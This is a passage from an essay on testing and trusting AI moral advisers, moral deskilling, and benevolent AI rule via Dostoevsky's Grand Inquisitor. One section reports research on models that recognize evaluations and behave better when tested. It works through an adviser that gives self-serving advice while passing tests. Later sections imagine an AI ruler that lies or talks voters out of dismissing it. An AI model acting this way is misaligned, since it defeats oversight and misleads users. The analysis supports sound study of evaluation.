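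He doesn't say that anyone should have refused their help. A patient can reasonably accept a cure from a machine whose makers are crooks. The test of fruits matters more for an adviser on how to live, because its results are the lives its users lead. If people grow colder to their children after consulting it for a year, their neighbours can notice without being as wise as the adviser. But they may notice too late to prevent much of the harm.

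In USCCB's *1 Thessalonians 5*, Paul tells a congregation not to despise prophecy but to test everything and keep what is good. Its members can therefore accept one piece of a prophet's advice and reject another. A group may also catch more faults than one person would. If five members each have a 30% chance of spotting a fault and look independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five ask the same chatbot whether the advice is sound, they may do no better than one person.

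USCCB's *1 John 4* gives Christians a specific test: whether a spirit acknowledges that Jesus Christ came in the flesh. John adds that the world listens to false prophets, so an adviser's popularity doesn't prove that it can be trusted.

Ignatius of Loyola, the sixteenth-century founder of the Jesuits, warns in *Spiritual Exercises* about deceivers who start by giving good advice. He thinks that both good and bad angels can comfort a person. The bad angel, disguised as an angel of light, suggests holy thoughts that suit a devout person and then leads her astray little by little. Ignatius therefore tells her to examine the beginning, middle and end of her thoughts. If they end in something bad, or less good than what she had planned, he considers that a clear sign of the evil spirit. She should then retrace the steps to recognize the pattern next time (331–334).

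The Jesuit Institute's *Spiritual Discernment* explains that these rules are for people who have learned to manage desolation and now risk being misled by false consolation. Ignatius had faced this danger as a student in Barcelona. According to Discerning Hearts' *Examples Discernment of Spirits Second Week Rules*, whenever he tried to memorize grammar, he had spiritual insights so delightful that he could learn nothing. He noticed that they were more vivid than any he had at prayer or Mass, and came to see them as a temptation.

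Suppose Peter has quarrelled with his brother and asks a chatbot how to make peace. It tells him to wait until he is calm, then to look after himself, then to set some limits. Each message sounds kind, but three months later he has blocked his brother's number. If he rereads the messages from the start, he may find the point at which the aim changed from making peace to feeling better. The Jesuits of Canada's *Guidelines For Discerning Spirits* suggests that spiritual guides use a similar method with people who set out to do something good and ended up discouraged. Those people meant well but lacked understanding or maturity, so the method can be useful even if no person or machine meant to deceive.

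The method works only if Peter remembers what he first wanted. If the chatbot has changed his view of what brothers owe each other, the ending will look good to him. It might even be good, for instance if his brother is violent and Peter was wrong to seek peace so quickly.

### Two hundred right answers

Suppose Anna runs a hospice where an AI has answered 200 questions about drug doses. A pharmacist checked every answer and found no mistakes. How much can Anna learn from this?

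If the AI's errors are independent and its true error rate is *p*, the chance of 200 correct answers in a row is (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰. At an error rate of 1.5%, that chance is just under 5%, so someone who sees 200 correct answers in a row can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.5%. A shortcut called the *rule of three* puts this upper limit at roughly 3/*n* after *n* cases with no errors.

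That result is useful, but at forty questions a week, a 1.5% error rate would still mean about 31 mistakes a year. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 correct answers in a row.

The limit applies only to questions like the ones the pharmacist checked. Suppose Anna now asks whether to tell a dying man that his estranged son has refused to visit. Nobody can check the AI's answer against an outcome, because nobody will learn how the man would have died if she had chosen differently. The 200 correct doses show that the AI knows pharmacology, and perhaps that it is careful, but they put no limit on how often it is wrong about questions like this one.

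Ignatius warns that even when comfort really comes from God, a person may form plans of her own in the warm feeling that follows. He says she should examine those plans before acting on them. Similarly, Anna's trust in the AI about doses could carry over to its advice about the son, where the AI hasn't earned it.

### Advisers that recognize a test

The calculation also assumes that the AI behaves the same whether or not someone is testing it. Some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a press release for a report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

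*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 AI models could tell records of tests from records of real conversations. Given one of each, a model would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than their predecessors.

But a model may recognize a test without acting on it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six models it examined internally distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones, which does not by itself show that they behave differently. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes research in which recognition changed behaviour by different amounts and in different directions across models, and other studies that found only small effects. Even so, *A Calibrated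 Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgment of whether a model's aims are safe, because the model seemed to recognize the test.

Suppose an adviser gives self-serving advice in 10% of real cases, but recognizes nine tests in ten and behaves well in those. It would then err in 1% of tests and have about a 13% chance of passing 200 tests without a mistake. If it did, the rule of three would put its error rate below 1.5%, even though the rate in real use is 10%. An adviser that recognized every test would always pass.

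Anna's 200 questions concerned real patients, so the AI had no artificial test to recognize. But an AI might still learn that a pharmacist checks its answers about doses while nobody checks its advice about estranged sons.

### Where the comparison with prophets fails

Prophets claimed that God had sent them, and a single failed prediction could disprove that claim because God doesn't make mistakes. Anna's AI makes no such claim, so if it gets one dose wrong, she should compare its error rate with the pharmacist's rather than reject it. It also doesn't tell her to worship other gods. The closest equivalent would be advice that abandons her purpose in consulting it, for example if it starts to favour the hospice's profits over its patients.

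People can also copy an AI, which nobody could do with Hananiah. A tester could give one copy Peter's account of the quarrel and another copy his brother's account of the same facts. If each copy tells its user he was right, the AI is flattering at least one of them. The tester can discover this without knowing which brother was right. Researchers can sometimes look inside the system too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. By adjusting its internal activations, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. But outsiders rarely have that access.

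Agreement between copies of one AI model is much weaker evidence. In 1 Kings 22, four hundred prophets tell King Ahab to attack, and he dies in the battle. Four hundred copies of one model share its training and blind spots, so their agreement may be little stronger evidence than one copy's answer.

Some biblical tests rely on fixed doctrine. Moses introduces his test in Deuteronomy 13 by telling the Israelites neither to add to God's commands nor to subtract from them, and John judges spirits by whether they confess a particular belief. Such a test can expose a deceiver, but if people apply it to every moral question, it will also reject an adviser who has correctly seen that they are wrong. In 1738, Quakers in Pennsylvania disowned Benjamin Lay, who had denounced fellow Quakers for owning slaves. Twenty years later, their yearly meeting began to discipline members who bought or sold slaves.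 An AI that agreed with Lay in 1738 would presumably have failed the same test.

A believer can reply that Lay appealed to a command his opponents already accepted, to treat others as you would have them treat you, which comes just before the warning about false prophets in Matthew 7. She might therefore allow an AI to challenge a rule by appealing to a deeper principle of her faith. She would then accept more correct reforms but also more errors, because a clever adviser can find a deep principle to support almost anything. She would also have to decide which principles are deepest. If she is certain that God revealed the rule, she can reject the advice without further inquiry. If the rule is only her church's interpretation of what God revealed, the AI's interpretation might be better.

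### Would a human judge pass?

An outcome-based critic can object that people rarely test human judges so strictly. A parole board doesn't have to decide 200 checkable cases without a mistake before it can keep a man in prison. Human judges may also behave better when someone is watching, and human advisers have long flattered kings. If the board rejects an AI for failing tests that its own members have never taken, the double standard harms prisoners and potential victims.

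That is a fair complaint about forecasts, and scoring the board and the AI on the same cases would address it. But there is also good reason to test the AI more strictly, because a judge with an odd prejudice affects the few hundred people who come before her each year, while an AI with the same prejudice could affect every prisoner in the country. Replacing the judges with one system would also remove the variety that lets people notice when one judge's decisions differ from the others'.

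Deuteronomy has different standards for judges and prophets. People must obey the judge in office without testing his accuracy, while a prophet, who claims to know what others can't, faces death if he falsely claims to speak for God. If a company claims only that its AI predicts reoffending better than the board does, it is fair to test the AI and the board the same way. But a claim that the AI knows better than anyone how much punishment a man deserves is more like a prophet's, and no number of accurate forecasts would establish it.

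## Does relying on accurate AI weaken moral judgment?

Suppose the parole board's AI passes every test anyone can devise, including tests of how much punishment a prisoner deserves. Helen, the member who made the formation-based objection, would still vote against using it. She expects the board to lose its own ability to judge if it relies on the AI, however good the AI is.

### Learning by doing

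Her argument goes back to Aristotle, who held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building, and just by doing just things. But he adds that someone who writes a correct sentence by luck or at someone else's direction isn't yet a grammarian, because the knowledge behind the sentence isn't his. Similarly, a just act shows that someone is a just person only if he knows what he is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled character.

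Maimonides, the twelfth-century Jewish jurist and philosopher, thought the number of good acts mattered more than their size. In his commentary on the Mishnah, he compares a man who gives a thousand gold coins to one person with a man who gives one coin on a thousand occasions. Only the second man becomes generous, because he has repeated the act of giving.

Aquinas argues in the *Summa* that virtues weaken through disuse because the influences they hold in check continue to act. A man who stops governing his temper, for example, still has angry impulses. Aquinas says the same about intellectual habits. People who stop using them become less able to judge correctly, as stray and misleading images crowd in.

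If these three are right, people gain and keep the ability to judge well by judging. A board that delegates its decisions judges less, so its members will slowly get worse at it, even if every answer they sign is right and prisoners get better decisions as a result.

But practice doesn't always improve people. Aristotle points out that playing the lyre produces bad players as well as good ones. Board members who never learn which of their decisions were mistaken may spend ten years reinforcing their prejudices. The bail judges in the study by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang had plenty of practice, yet one shocking case still made the weaker ones harsher towards unrelated defendants. Helen could say that judging improves people only when someone corrects them. That is plausible, but an accurate AI would be a very good source of corrections.

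Deference can also be a form of training. Al-Ghazali compares building character to learning calligraphy, in which the student copies a master's letters until they come naturally. He tells a novice to cling to his spiritual guide like a blind man on a riverbank, and says the novice gains more from his guide's mistakes than from being right on his own. So al-Ghazali agrees with Helen that getting the right answer isn't the purpose of training, but he concludes the novice should defer. Helen could best reply that a good guide watches the novice and changes the lessons as he grows, while the parole system just issues ratings.

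Aquinas thinks practice isn't the only source of virtue. In his view, God gives people faith, hope and charity directly, and their own acts can then strengthen these virtues but couldn't have produced them. A Christian who agrees can worry about delegation without believing that it takes away her only way of becoming good.

### Moral deskilling

Secular writers discuss the same worry under the name of *moral deskilling*. Green's *Artificial intelligence decision making and moral deskilling* defines it as losing skill at moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor developed the idea and first applied it to soldiers. In *The Future of Military Virtue* (2013), she distinguishes moral skill from virtue. A soldier with moral skill can tell when a situation calls for restraint, and a virtuous soldier also shows restraint reliably and for the right reasons.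 Since virtue requires the skill, she argues, automated weapons that deprive soldiers of practice could eventually deprive armies of virtue. She thinks this could happen even if a human supervises the weapons and can step in.

Vallor says that whether a technology has this effect is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. She notes that office computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding jobs. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* (2017), she is less hopeful about the next round of automation, because machine expertise may look like a cheap substitute for human wisdom, and economic conditions may keep better work from replacing the work that machines take.

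Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Vallor treats military virtue as if people could learn it only in war. One of Vallor's examples is Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot who came upon US soldiers massacring villagers at My Lai in 1968 and landed between the soldiers and people trying to escape. Hovd points to Thompson's upbringing in Georgia, in a family that valued integrity and denounced the racism around it, and to his involvement in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal Church. Hovd adds that if people could learn to judge soldiers' conduct only in war, civilians would be in no position to oversee an army.

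If moral skills carry over in this way, the parole board's moral judgment is in less danger than Helen thinks. Her colleagues would lose some skills specific to the job, perhaps including the ability to spot rehearsed remorse. But they would still exercise moral judgment at home, when they decide whether to forgive a brother or how hard to be on a teenager who lied. This reply works only as long as they make those decisions themselves rather than leaving them to AI.

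Hovd thinks deskilling is more likely to come from institutions than from individual psychology, because a professional's virtues depend partly on what her institution lets her do. Even a wise board member can't show mercy if the board has abolished hearings and given her twelve seconds to sign each form. Accurate AI makes both changes tempting, although it doesn't require either.

*Epistemic Automation and the Deformation of the Human* (2026), an article in the journal *Religions*, argues on theological grounds that when people delegate judgment, their capacity for it doesn't simply move to the machine, but "atrophies, transforms, or is redefined." The article calls this a deformation of agency and describes three forms, which affect attention, responsibility, and receptivity to truth. On the parole board, attention would shift from the prisoner to his score, and responsibility would be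 so spread out that no member felt it. Christians cultivate receptivity to truth through slow practices such as interpreting scripture and discerning together, and they may lose it if faster methods replace those practices.

The word "deformation" implies that human agency has a proper form, and the article says that agency is ordered towards truth and goodness. A critic who judges by outcomes could reply that a more accurate adviser would bring people closer to the truth. The article's answer relies on what Aquinas calls connatural knowledge, which changes the person who has it. In Aquinas's example, someone who has studied ethics can work out what chastity requires, while a chaste person knows it by inclination. An AI could teach Helen's colleagues which prisoners deserve mercy without making them more merciful.

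That difference is real, and more accurate AI wouldn't remove it. But it shows only that a correct answer doesn't by itself make anyone better. The article offers no data for the stronger claim that delegated capacities atrophy, leaving people worse than they were.

### Would a perfect machine leave anything to lose?

The board's skill might matter as a backup when the AI fails, or it might matter in itself, because judging well is part of living well.

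The instrumental reason depends on how often the AI is unavailable. In the earlier example, people made 50 errors per thousand decisions and the AI made 30. Suppose the AI is unavailable for 1% of the board's thousand cases a year, so people must decide ten of them, and that members who have lost their skill would make 150 errors per thousand. In those ten cases, a practised board would make 0.5 errors on average and an unpractised one 1.5, so staying in practice would prevent an average of one error a year.

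If members stay in practice by deciding 200 cases themselves while the AI is working, they will make ten errors where the AI would have made six. Practice therefore adds four errors a year and prevents one. The added and prevented errors would balance only if the system were unavailable for 4% of cases, and a more reliable system would make the net increase in errors larger.

This calculation leaves out failures that nobody notices. People can easily tell when an AI has stopped working, but one that has slowly become too harsh still produces an output, and only someone who can judge cases will see that something is wrong. Hovd quotes a later paper in which Vallor asks what wisdom future supervisors could offer their machines if they had never gained the relevant experience. That is a strong reason to keep people skilled for now, though if the AI were permanently reliable, there would be no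 faults for them to notice.

Only the intrinsic reason, that moral skills are valuable in themselves, would clearly still hold if AI were permanently reliable. Vallor compares these skills to handicrafts. She writes that even if machines could make every beautiful and useful object, it would be sad if people could no longer make any, and she thinks moral skills have far more of this kind of value. Harcourt's praise for Pope Leo's concern with "interior freedom" fits this reason too, since a person's freedom matters even when nothing has gone wrong.

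Still, people can lose some skills without harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of people who lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. They count losing a skill as the kind of harm they are studying only if people need the skill to see the world accurately, to sense what matters to them or to act on their values. By that test, the board's members could safely lose the ability to add up the points on a risk form. But a member who loses the ability to notice that a man is ashamed will also miss shame in her own son when he is in trouble.

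The intrinsic reason can also seem to imply that people who can't judge for themselves have less valuable lives. Some people with severe intellectual disabilities rely on others for almost every decision, and most believers would strongly deny that their lives are worth less. Helen can answer that judging well is one good among many, and that giving up an ability is different from never having had it. A violinist who lets her skill fade has lost something that her unmusical neighbour never had. This is a fair answer, but it means that people can live well without judging well, and so might sometimes have to give it up for someone else's sake.

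### What researchers have measured

The best-known evidence that AI weakens its users' skills comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced an AI to highlight possible growths in late 2021. Doctors there then used the AI for some examinations but not others. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before the AI arrived with unaided ones from the three months after.

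The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) after. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. All 19 doctors were experienced, having each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

However, the study didn't randomly assign patients to the two periods, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. This is more plausible because even when the doctors used the AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is below their unaided rate before it arrived. Either the doctors had lost more skill in three months than the AI could make up for, or something else had changed, such as the patients or the workload. The study also didn't test whether the doctors' skill returned once they stopped using the AI. And spotting a growth depends on trained eyesight, which may fade faster or more slowly than a sense of fairness.

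Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, studied something closer to moral judgment. They used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower the user. A conversation had this potential if it might distort the user's picture of reality, if the user handed value judgments to the AI, or if the user had it make or carry out value-laden decisions.

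Severe potential was rare. The most common kind, distortion of the user's picture of reality, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, or fewer than 1,500 in the whole sample. Rates were higher in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Over 50 to 100 exchanges or more, some users asked the AI what to say to a romantic interest and sent its wording almost unchanged. In other conversations, the AI called people in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" without asking what the user valued.

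Users seem to like such conversations. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. They also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the mix of people leaving ratings may have changed. But some users who sent messages drafted by the AI later regretted it and said things like "it wasn't me".

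These figures don't show whether anyone's judgment declined. The tool rated one conversation at a time, so it couldn't follow a user from one year to the next. The definition of disempowerment also concerns what happens to people in a given situation rather than what they remain able to do, and a man who copies out an AI's apology may still be able to write his own.

The definition also measures something slightly different from what worries Helen. Sharma and colleagues think each person must discover his own values, and they ask whether his judgments are true to the values he has. A spiteful man who sincerely values revenge could pass that test when he gets an AI's help with it, but Maimonides would say he was practising spite.

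So neither study measures a lasting loss of moral skill. *TWCF Project Description*, a research proposal from the Australian National University, addresses the question more directly. The researchers plan laboratory experiments on the causes of moral deskilling, for example by giving participants an opportunity to cheat on a task, but the proposal reports no results. They compare the decline they expect in moral skill to what would happen to legal skill if computers decided cases. Lawyers would study how to predict the computer instead of thinking through the reasons for its judgments.

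A direct test would randomly assign some people to follow an AI's moral advice for a year and others to decide without it. Researchers would then take the AI away and give both groups unfamiliar cases, once immediately and again some months later. If the first group did worse both times, Helen would have good evidence for her prediction. The colonoscopy results and the Claude conversations only make it plausible.

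### Advisers that teach

Even if following an AI's verdicts weakens people's judgment, an AI doesn't have to give verdicts. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, distinguish two ways of learning from someone. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she takes his word for it. If he points at the window, she looks and sees for herself. An *authority machine* works in the first way. It could tell a user to order the vegan pizza instead of the steak. An *inspiration machine* works in the second way, and might ask the user why someone would choose the vegan pizza.

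They favour a Socratic adviser, which mostly asks questions. They argue that someone who has only followed a machine's instructions is no better off when it breaks down than before she had it, because she never gained the moral understanding that Hills describes. They also mention a study in which professional Go players played better after watching how an AI approached the game.

They don't think it would be enough for users to enter their own values and let the AI apply them, though that sounds respectful of a user's conscience. A man who entered his values at 25 would get advice that never questioned them, and he might feel that his moral work was done.

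In *Against Moral Deference*, a paper in an undergraduate philosophy journal, Yang asks whether a technically perfect AI would still be cause for worry. Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman had answered that it might erode *phronesis*, Aristotle's word for practical wisdom. Yang argues that it needn't, provided that people keep final responsibility. In Yang's view, an AI can take over the tiring lower-level work, which leaves people more attention for the hard part, and people can learn from their disagreements with it.

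The board could use this suggestion immediately. Suppose Helen wants to refuse a man parole, and the AI would release him. The AI could show her the case of a similar prisoner whom she voted to release last spring and prompt her to explain the difference. She might find a good reason, or realize that she had been in a bad mood. Either way, she would learn something about her own judgment.

One difficulty is that people may not want a tutor. Thinking through a moral problem is tiring, and users in Sharma and colleagues' study gave high ratings to conversations in which the AI did it for them. A company that sells a Socratic adviser will have to compete with companies whose AI just gives the answer.

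The other difficulty also arose for the head teacher who judged for herself. If the AI is still right more often than a person who has thought hard about its questions, leaving the decision to her adds mistakes. Those mistakes affect prisoners and their possible victims, who haven't agreed to bear them for the sake of her moral education.

### Practising on other people

Medicine has long faced a version of this problem, because surgeons learn by operating on people. Suppose a trainee harms 4% of her patients at first, and her rate falls steadily until, after 200 operations, it matches her teacher's 2%. She will harm about six of those 200 patients, while he would have harmed four. Hospitals try to reduce the extra injuries through supervision, but they accept some because they need trainees to replace the surgeons who retire.

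Now suppose a machine harms only 1% of patients and never breaks down. Training her would injure about four more patients than using the machine, which would harm only two of the 200. No future patient would need her skill. The main benefit of training her would be that she becomes a surgeon, which might be wonderful for her, but no hospital could decently give that as its reason to the four patients.

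This is the strongest reply to the formation-based objection, and it seems right but incomplete. If the board keeps deciding its thousand cases a year so that its members can grow in wisdom, it makes 20 more errors than the AI would. A man who spends an extra year in prison because of one of those errors could fairly say that the board members should find a way to grow in wisdom that doesn't harm other people.

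Helen might answer that societies already let people learn at others' expense. In *Democracy in America*, Alexis de Tocqueville wrote that he didn't know whether juries were useful to the people whose cases they heard, but was sure they were very good for the jurors. He thought of the jury as a free public school that taught citizens about law and fairness. Landes and colleagues describe a related argument by the philosopher Iskra Fileva, who thinks people owe it to their community to use their own moral reasoning. In her view, someone who only defers is free-riding on everyone else's reasoning.

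In both arguments, other people benefit when someone learns to judge. That makes the resulting mistakes easier to justify, but it turns Helen's intrinsic reason back into an instrumental one. A critic can then ask how large the benefit is, and whether it justifies 20 mistaken parole decisions a year. Jurors can use what they learn when they vote, but educating a handful of board members does much less for the public.

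Helen could also look for harmless ways to practise. Each board member could write down her own verdict before seeing the AI's, let the AI's stand, and compare the two. This would take time but add no errors. Vallor doubts that such exercises are enough, since she thinks soldiers can't acquire virtue in a classroom or even a simulator. Maimonides's generous man wouldn't have become generous by giving away a thousand toy coins, and a member who knows her verdict changes nothing may stop trying.

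The board might avoid this problem by letting a member decide the cases in which the AI rates release and refusal about equally. Her decisions would affect real prisoners, but her mistakes would add little to the expected harm. If there were 100 such cases a year, she would get plenty of serious practice. She wouldn't decide cases in which she disagrees with a confident AI, but those are the cases in which a prisoner or a future victim has most reason to want her overruled.

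Most moral practice takes place in families and friendships, where people have to apologize, keep awkward promises and tell each other unwelcome truths. The church documents concentrate on war, courts and hospitals, but the formation-based objection has more force at home, because that is where people learn whatever judgment they bring to work. Sharma and colleagues found higher rates of disempowerment potential in conversations about personal matters.

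Patients and prisoners are worse off when a less accurate person insists on judging for herself, but someone receiving an apology may not be. Suppose Peter has quarrelled with his brother and asks a chatbot to write an apology. The chatbot will probably write a more tactful letter than Peter would, but his brother might still prefer a clumsy one that Peter had struggled over. If so, Peter can practise moral judgment by writing the letter himself without leaving anyone else worse off.

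## Would benevolent rule by a superhuman AI be acceptable?

Peter can write his own letter to his brother under almost any government. He would get much less practice under a ruler that settled his quarrels, chose his job and told him whom to marry, even if it meant well and was nearly always right. The best-known defence of such a ruler is a cardinal's speech in "The Grand Inquisitor", a chapter of Fyodor Dostoevsky's novel *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880, Book V, chapter 5).

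### The cardinal's speech

Ivan Karamazov, who has turned against God, tells his brother Alyosha, a novice monk, about a poem he has made up. In sixteenth-century Seville, the Grand Inquisitor, a cardinal of almost ninety, has burned nearly a hundred heretics. The next day Christ walks quietly into the city, and everyone recognizes him. He heals a blind man and raises a dead girl. The Inquisitor sees this and has him arrested, and the crowd makes way for the guards.

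That night the old man visits the cell to explain why he will burn his prisoner in the morning. He recalls how the devil tempted Jesus to turn stones into bread, throw himself off the temple so that angels would catch him, and rule all the kingdoms of the world. Jesus refused each time, and the Inquisitor thinks he was wrong. Bread would have won people's obedience, a miracle would have spared them from believing without proof, and worldly power would have united them in peace. Instead, the Inquisitor says, Jesus left people free to decide what is good and evil, which hardly any of them can bear. He says the Church has corrected this mistake with "miracle, mystery and authority".

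Once the system is finished, the rulers will take the bread people have baked and hand it back to them, and people will be grateful. They will bring the rulers their most painful secrets and gladly believe whatever answer they get. The rulers will decide who may have children. They will promise everyone heaven, although the Inquisitor thinks there is nothing after death. Only the hundred thousand people who know the secret will be unhappy.

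Christ says nothing and kisses him on the lips. The old man shudders, opens the door and tells him never to come back.

Without the burnings, the Inquisitor's argument runs like this:

1. Most people can't bear to decide for themselves what is right, and will hand the decision to anyone who can quiet their consciences.
2. Free people also fail to share their bread, and they kill one another over what to worship.
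3. So most people are happier if someone feeds them, decides for them and gives them all the same thing to believe.
4. Anyone who loves people wants them to be happy, and asks no more of them than they can bear.
5. So anyone who loves people will take away their freedom.

*Fyodor Dostoevsky's The Grand Inquisitor*, a University of Notre Dame teaching page from God and the Good Life, describes the disagreement as a choice between comfort and freedom, but the Inquisitor offers more than comfort. He agrees that people need something to live for, and thinks they would rather die than go on without it, even with plenty of bread. He also appeals to fairness, asking what will happen to the millions who are too weak for freedom, even if it may suit a few thousand saints.

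Some people welcome a way out of hard moral choices, as Krügel and colleagues suggested about the participants in their bridge experiment. Even if most people are like that, it wouldn't justify ruling everyone, because a loving ruler could relieve the people who asked and leave the others alone. The Inquisitor can't allow this, because he has promised unity as well as relief. He thinks people want to worship something that nobody disputes, which a single heretic would make impossible.

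### Readers for and against

Alyosha protests that the poem praises Jesus, though Ivan meant it to blame him, and that real inquisitors want power and money. Brown (2021) writes in *D.H. Lawrence, the Grand Inquisitor, and Fascism* that most critics think Dostoevsky sided with Alyosha. One of them, the Russian Christian philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, wrote in 1935 that for Dostoevsky, authority in religion belongs to the spirit of the Antichrist, and that its defenders always claim to be protecting the "little ones". He saw the Inquisitor's methods in Russian Orthodoxy and Communism as well as in Rome.

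The novelist D. H. Lawrence largely took the Inquisitor's side in an introduction he wrote in 1930. He thought that most people can't tell money from life, and that anyone who loves them must accept this and let a wiser few take charge of the bread. *Lawrence, Dostoevsky and the Last Temptation by Christ* (Brown, 2018) explains that Lawrence rejected only the burnings, because he thought a man so tender toward human weakness could never have burned anyone. Lawrence took Christ's kiss as a sign of agreement. Brown considers this a misreading, and the kiss could equally be forgiveness. *The Grand Inquisitor* (1954), an essay on the chapter, connects it with Dostoevsky's idea of a meek Russian Christianity and contrasts it with a Victor Hugo poem in which Christ answers a cardinal angrily.

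Christ answers the Inquisitor only with a kiss, which doesn't refute his argument, so readers have to find their own answer. Alyosha's answer, that such rulers really want power, is a good objection to rule by cardinals, but it fails against an AI that is assumed to be benevolent. On the Inquisitor's own terms, such an AI would even be a better ruler than he is, because it might not need a hundred thousand unhappy people to guard its secrets.

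Several writers have noticed the resemblance between benevolent AI rule and Dostoevsky's Grand Inquisitor. The Post Calvin's *…our limitations are what make us human* suggests that AI may be a new Grand Inquisitor, "a benevolent pseudo-dictator of our own making", and asks what would be left for people to do. The Catholic column *Not About AI* says at the start that it won't discuss AI, then retells Dostoevsky's chapter as a warning against trading freedom for comfort. But the Inquisitor also lies to people, despises them and gives them no way out, and it is unclear how much of the horror would remain without those faults.

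### Removing the faults

Imagine a country where an AI sets the taxes, runs the hospitals, assigns everyone a job and approves every marriage. Nobody goes hungry. Clara wanted to be a baker, but the AI made her a nurse, and she is happier than she would have been at the bakery.

At first the AI tells Clara that an elected parliament made these decisions, but it doesn't need to lie. The Inquisitor had to, because his people's happiness depends on a heaven he doesn't believe in. The AI's food and medicine are real, so it could tell the truth and still deliver most of what it promised. It would be an improvement for Clara to know that the AI runs her life, but she still wouldn't be running it herself.

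Contempt is harder to remove. The Inquisitor calls people weak, vile and childish. An AI need not agree, but it can still treat people with contempt by making their personal decisions for them. A surgeon who operates on a competent woman without asking her insults her, even if he is humble and the operation goes well. Choosing Clara's husband for her is insulting in the same way. Setting her tax rate is not, because everyone has to live under the same tax law and somebody has to write it. So to avoid treating Clara with contempt, the AI must let her choose her own job and husband, and at most advise her.

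The third fault is that nobody can leave. *What If Instead of Making Paperclips We Asked an AI Super-Intelligence* describes the thought experiment behind Béchard's novel about a well-meaning AI. Everyone on Earth wakes up alone in a room. An AI announces that it has separated them forever, for their own protection. It builds each person a world to suit their desires, but nobody can refuse the arrangement.

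Clara's country could avoid this by voting every four years on whether to dismiss its AI. The vote would mean little if people no longer knew how to run a hospital, or if the AI could talk them out of dismissing it. The Inquisitor expects to persuade people that they will become free only when they give up their freedom to him. A very persuasive AI could win every vote that way, so it should stay out of the campaign.

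With these changes, the AI can still feed people, but it can no longer offer everything the Inquisitor did. If a quarter of the country votes to dismiss it each time, it hasn't given people the undisputed authority he thinks they crave.

### Is the loss of freedom enough?

Clara has lost her say over taxes and hospitals between votes. The loss is real but small for her personally, since she had only one vote among millions under the old parliament.

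The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that the size of Clara's vote doesn't determine whether she is free. On his account, a slave whose kindly master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked. People under a benevolent AI that they can't dismiss are in the same position. With a working vote, the country as a whole has power over the AI. Clara can't dismiss it by herself, but the same is true of a parliament.

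So the loss of freedom alone doesn't seem to make rule by an honest AI unacceptable, if the AI sticks to common business and people really can dismiss it. Someone might still object, on grounds of legitimacy, that a government must give its citizens reasons they can follow. A believer might object that God entrusted dominion over the earth to human beings. But people who can dismiss the AI would seem to keep that dominion, just as a landowner keeps his land when he hires a manager he can sack.

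It would be wrong for an AI to choose Clara's husband, even if the AI were honest and the country could vote it out. She would lose her freedom, and the vote wouldn't protect her, because a majority might be happy with their own marriages and keep the system. The religious objection is more fundamental, because Ivan's Christ wants people to love him freely. An AI could get Clara to church every Sunday, but it couldn't love God for her, however good its judgment became.

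How worrying it is to delegate a judgment depends on what the judgment is about. Immanuel Kant complained about people who let others think for them, and *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026), a paper about AI in mathematics, quotes his list of guardians: a book that understands for me, a pastor who has a conscience for me, and a physician who judges my diet. The paper adds a machine that proves theorems for me. Clara can let an AI judge her diet and stay free, as long as she may ignore its advice. But if she lets it act as her conscience, she gives up something that nobody else can do for her.

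### Samuel's warning about kings

In 1 Samuel 8, the elders of Israel complain that the prophet Samuel has grown old and that his sons, whom he has made judges, take bribes. They ask for a king to judge them, as other nations have. They argue, much as supporters of AI government do, that the current human judges do badly.

In 1 Samuel 8, Samuel warns the Israelites that a king will put their sons in his chariots and their daughters in his kitchens, give their best fields to his officials and take a tenth of their grain. They will become his slaves, and when they cry out, God will not answer. Most of this is a prediction about how kings behave, so it might not apply to a benevolent AI. But Samuel is also warning that the people will have no way out, and a kind first king would not fix that, because his grandson might be cruel.

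God also tells Samuel that the people have rejected him as their king. That complaint would apply to a good ruler too. But it can't be a ban on all human or artificial government, because God then tells Samuel to give them a king. Deuteronomy 17 allows a king as long as he doesn't acquire too many horses and wives or too much gold, and reads the law every day so that he doesn't think himself above his people. A believer could accept an AI ruler on similar terms, if it stayed under laws that people had made and nobody treated it as a god.

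Unlike the Inquisitor, God here tells the people the truth about what they want and lets them choose it, though he thinks they are choosing badly. Their choice also bound people who hadn't made it. Three reigns later, their descendants asked Rehoboam for lighter burdens and had to revolt when he refused. A vote every four years would let each generation decide again.

### If people treated the AI as God

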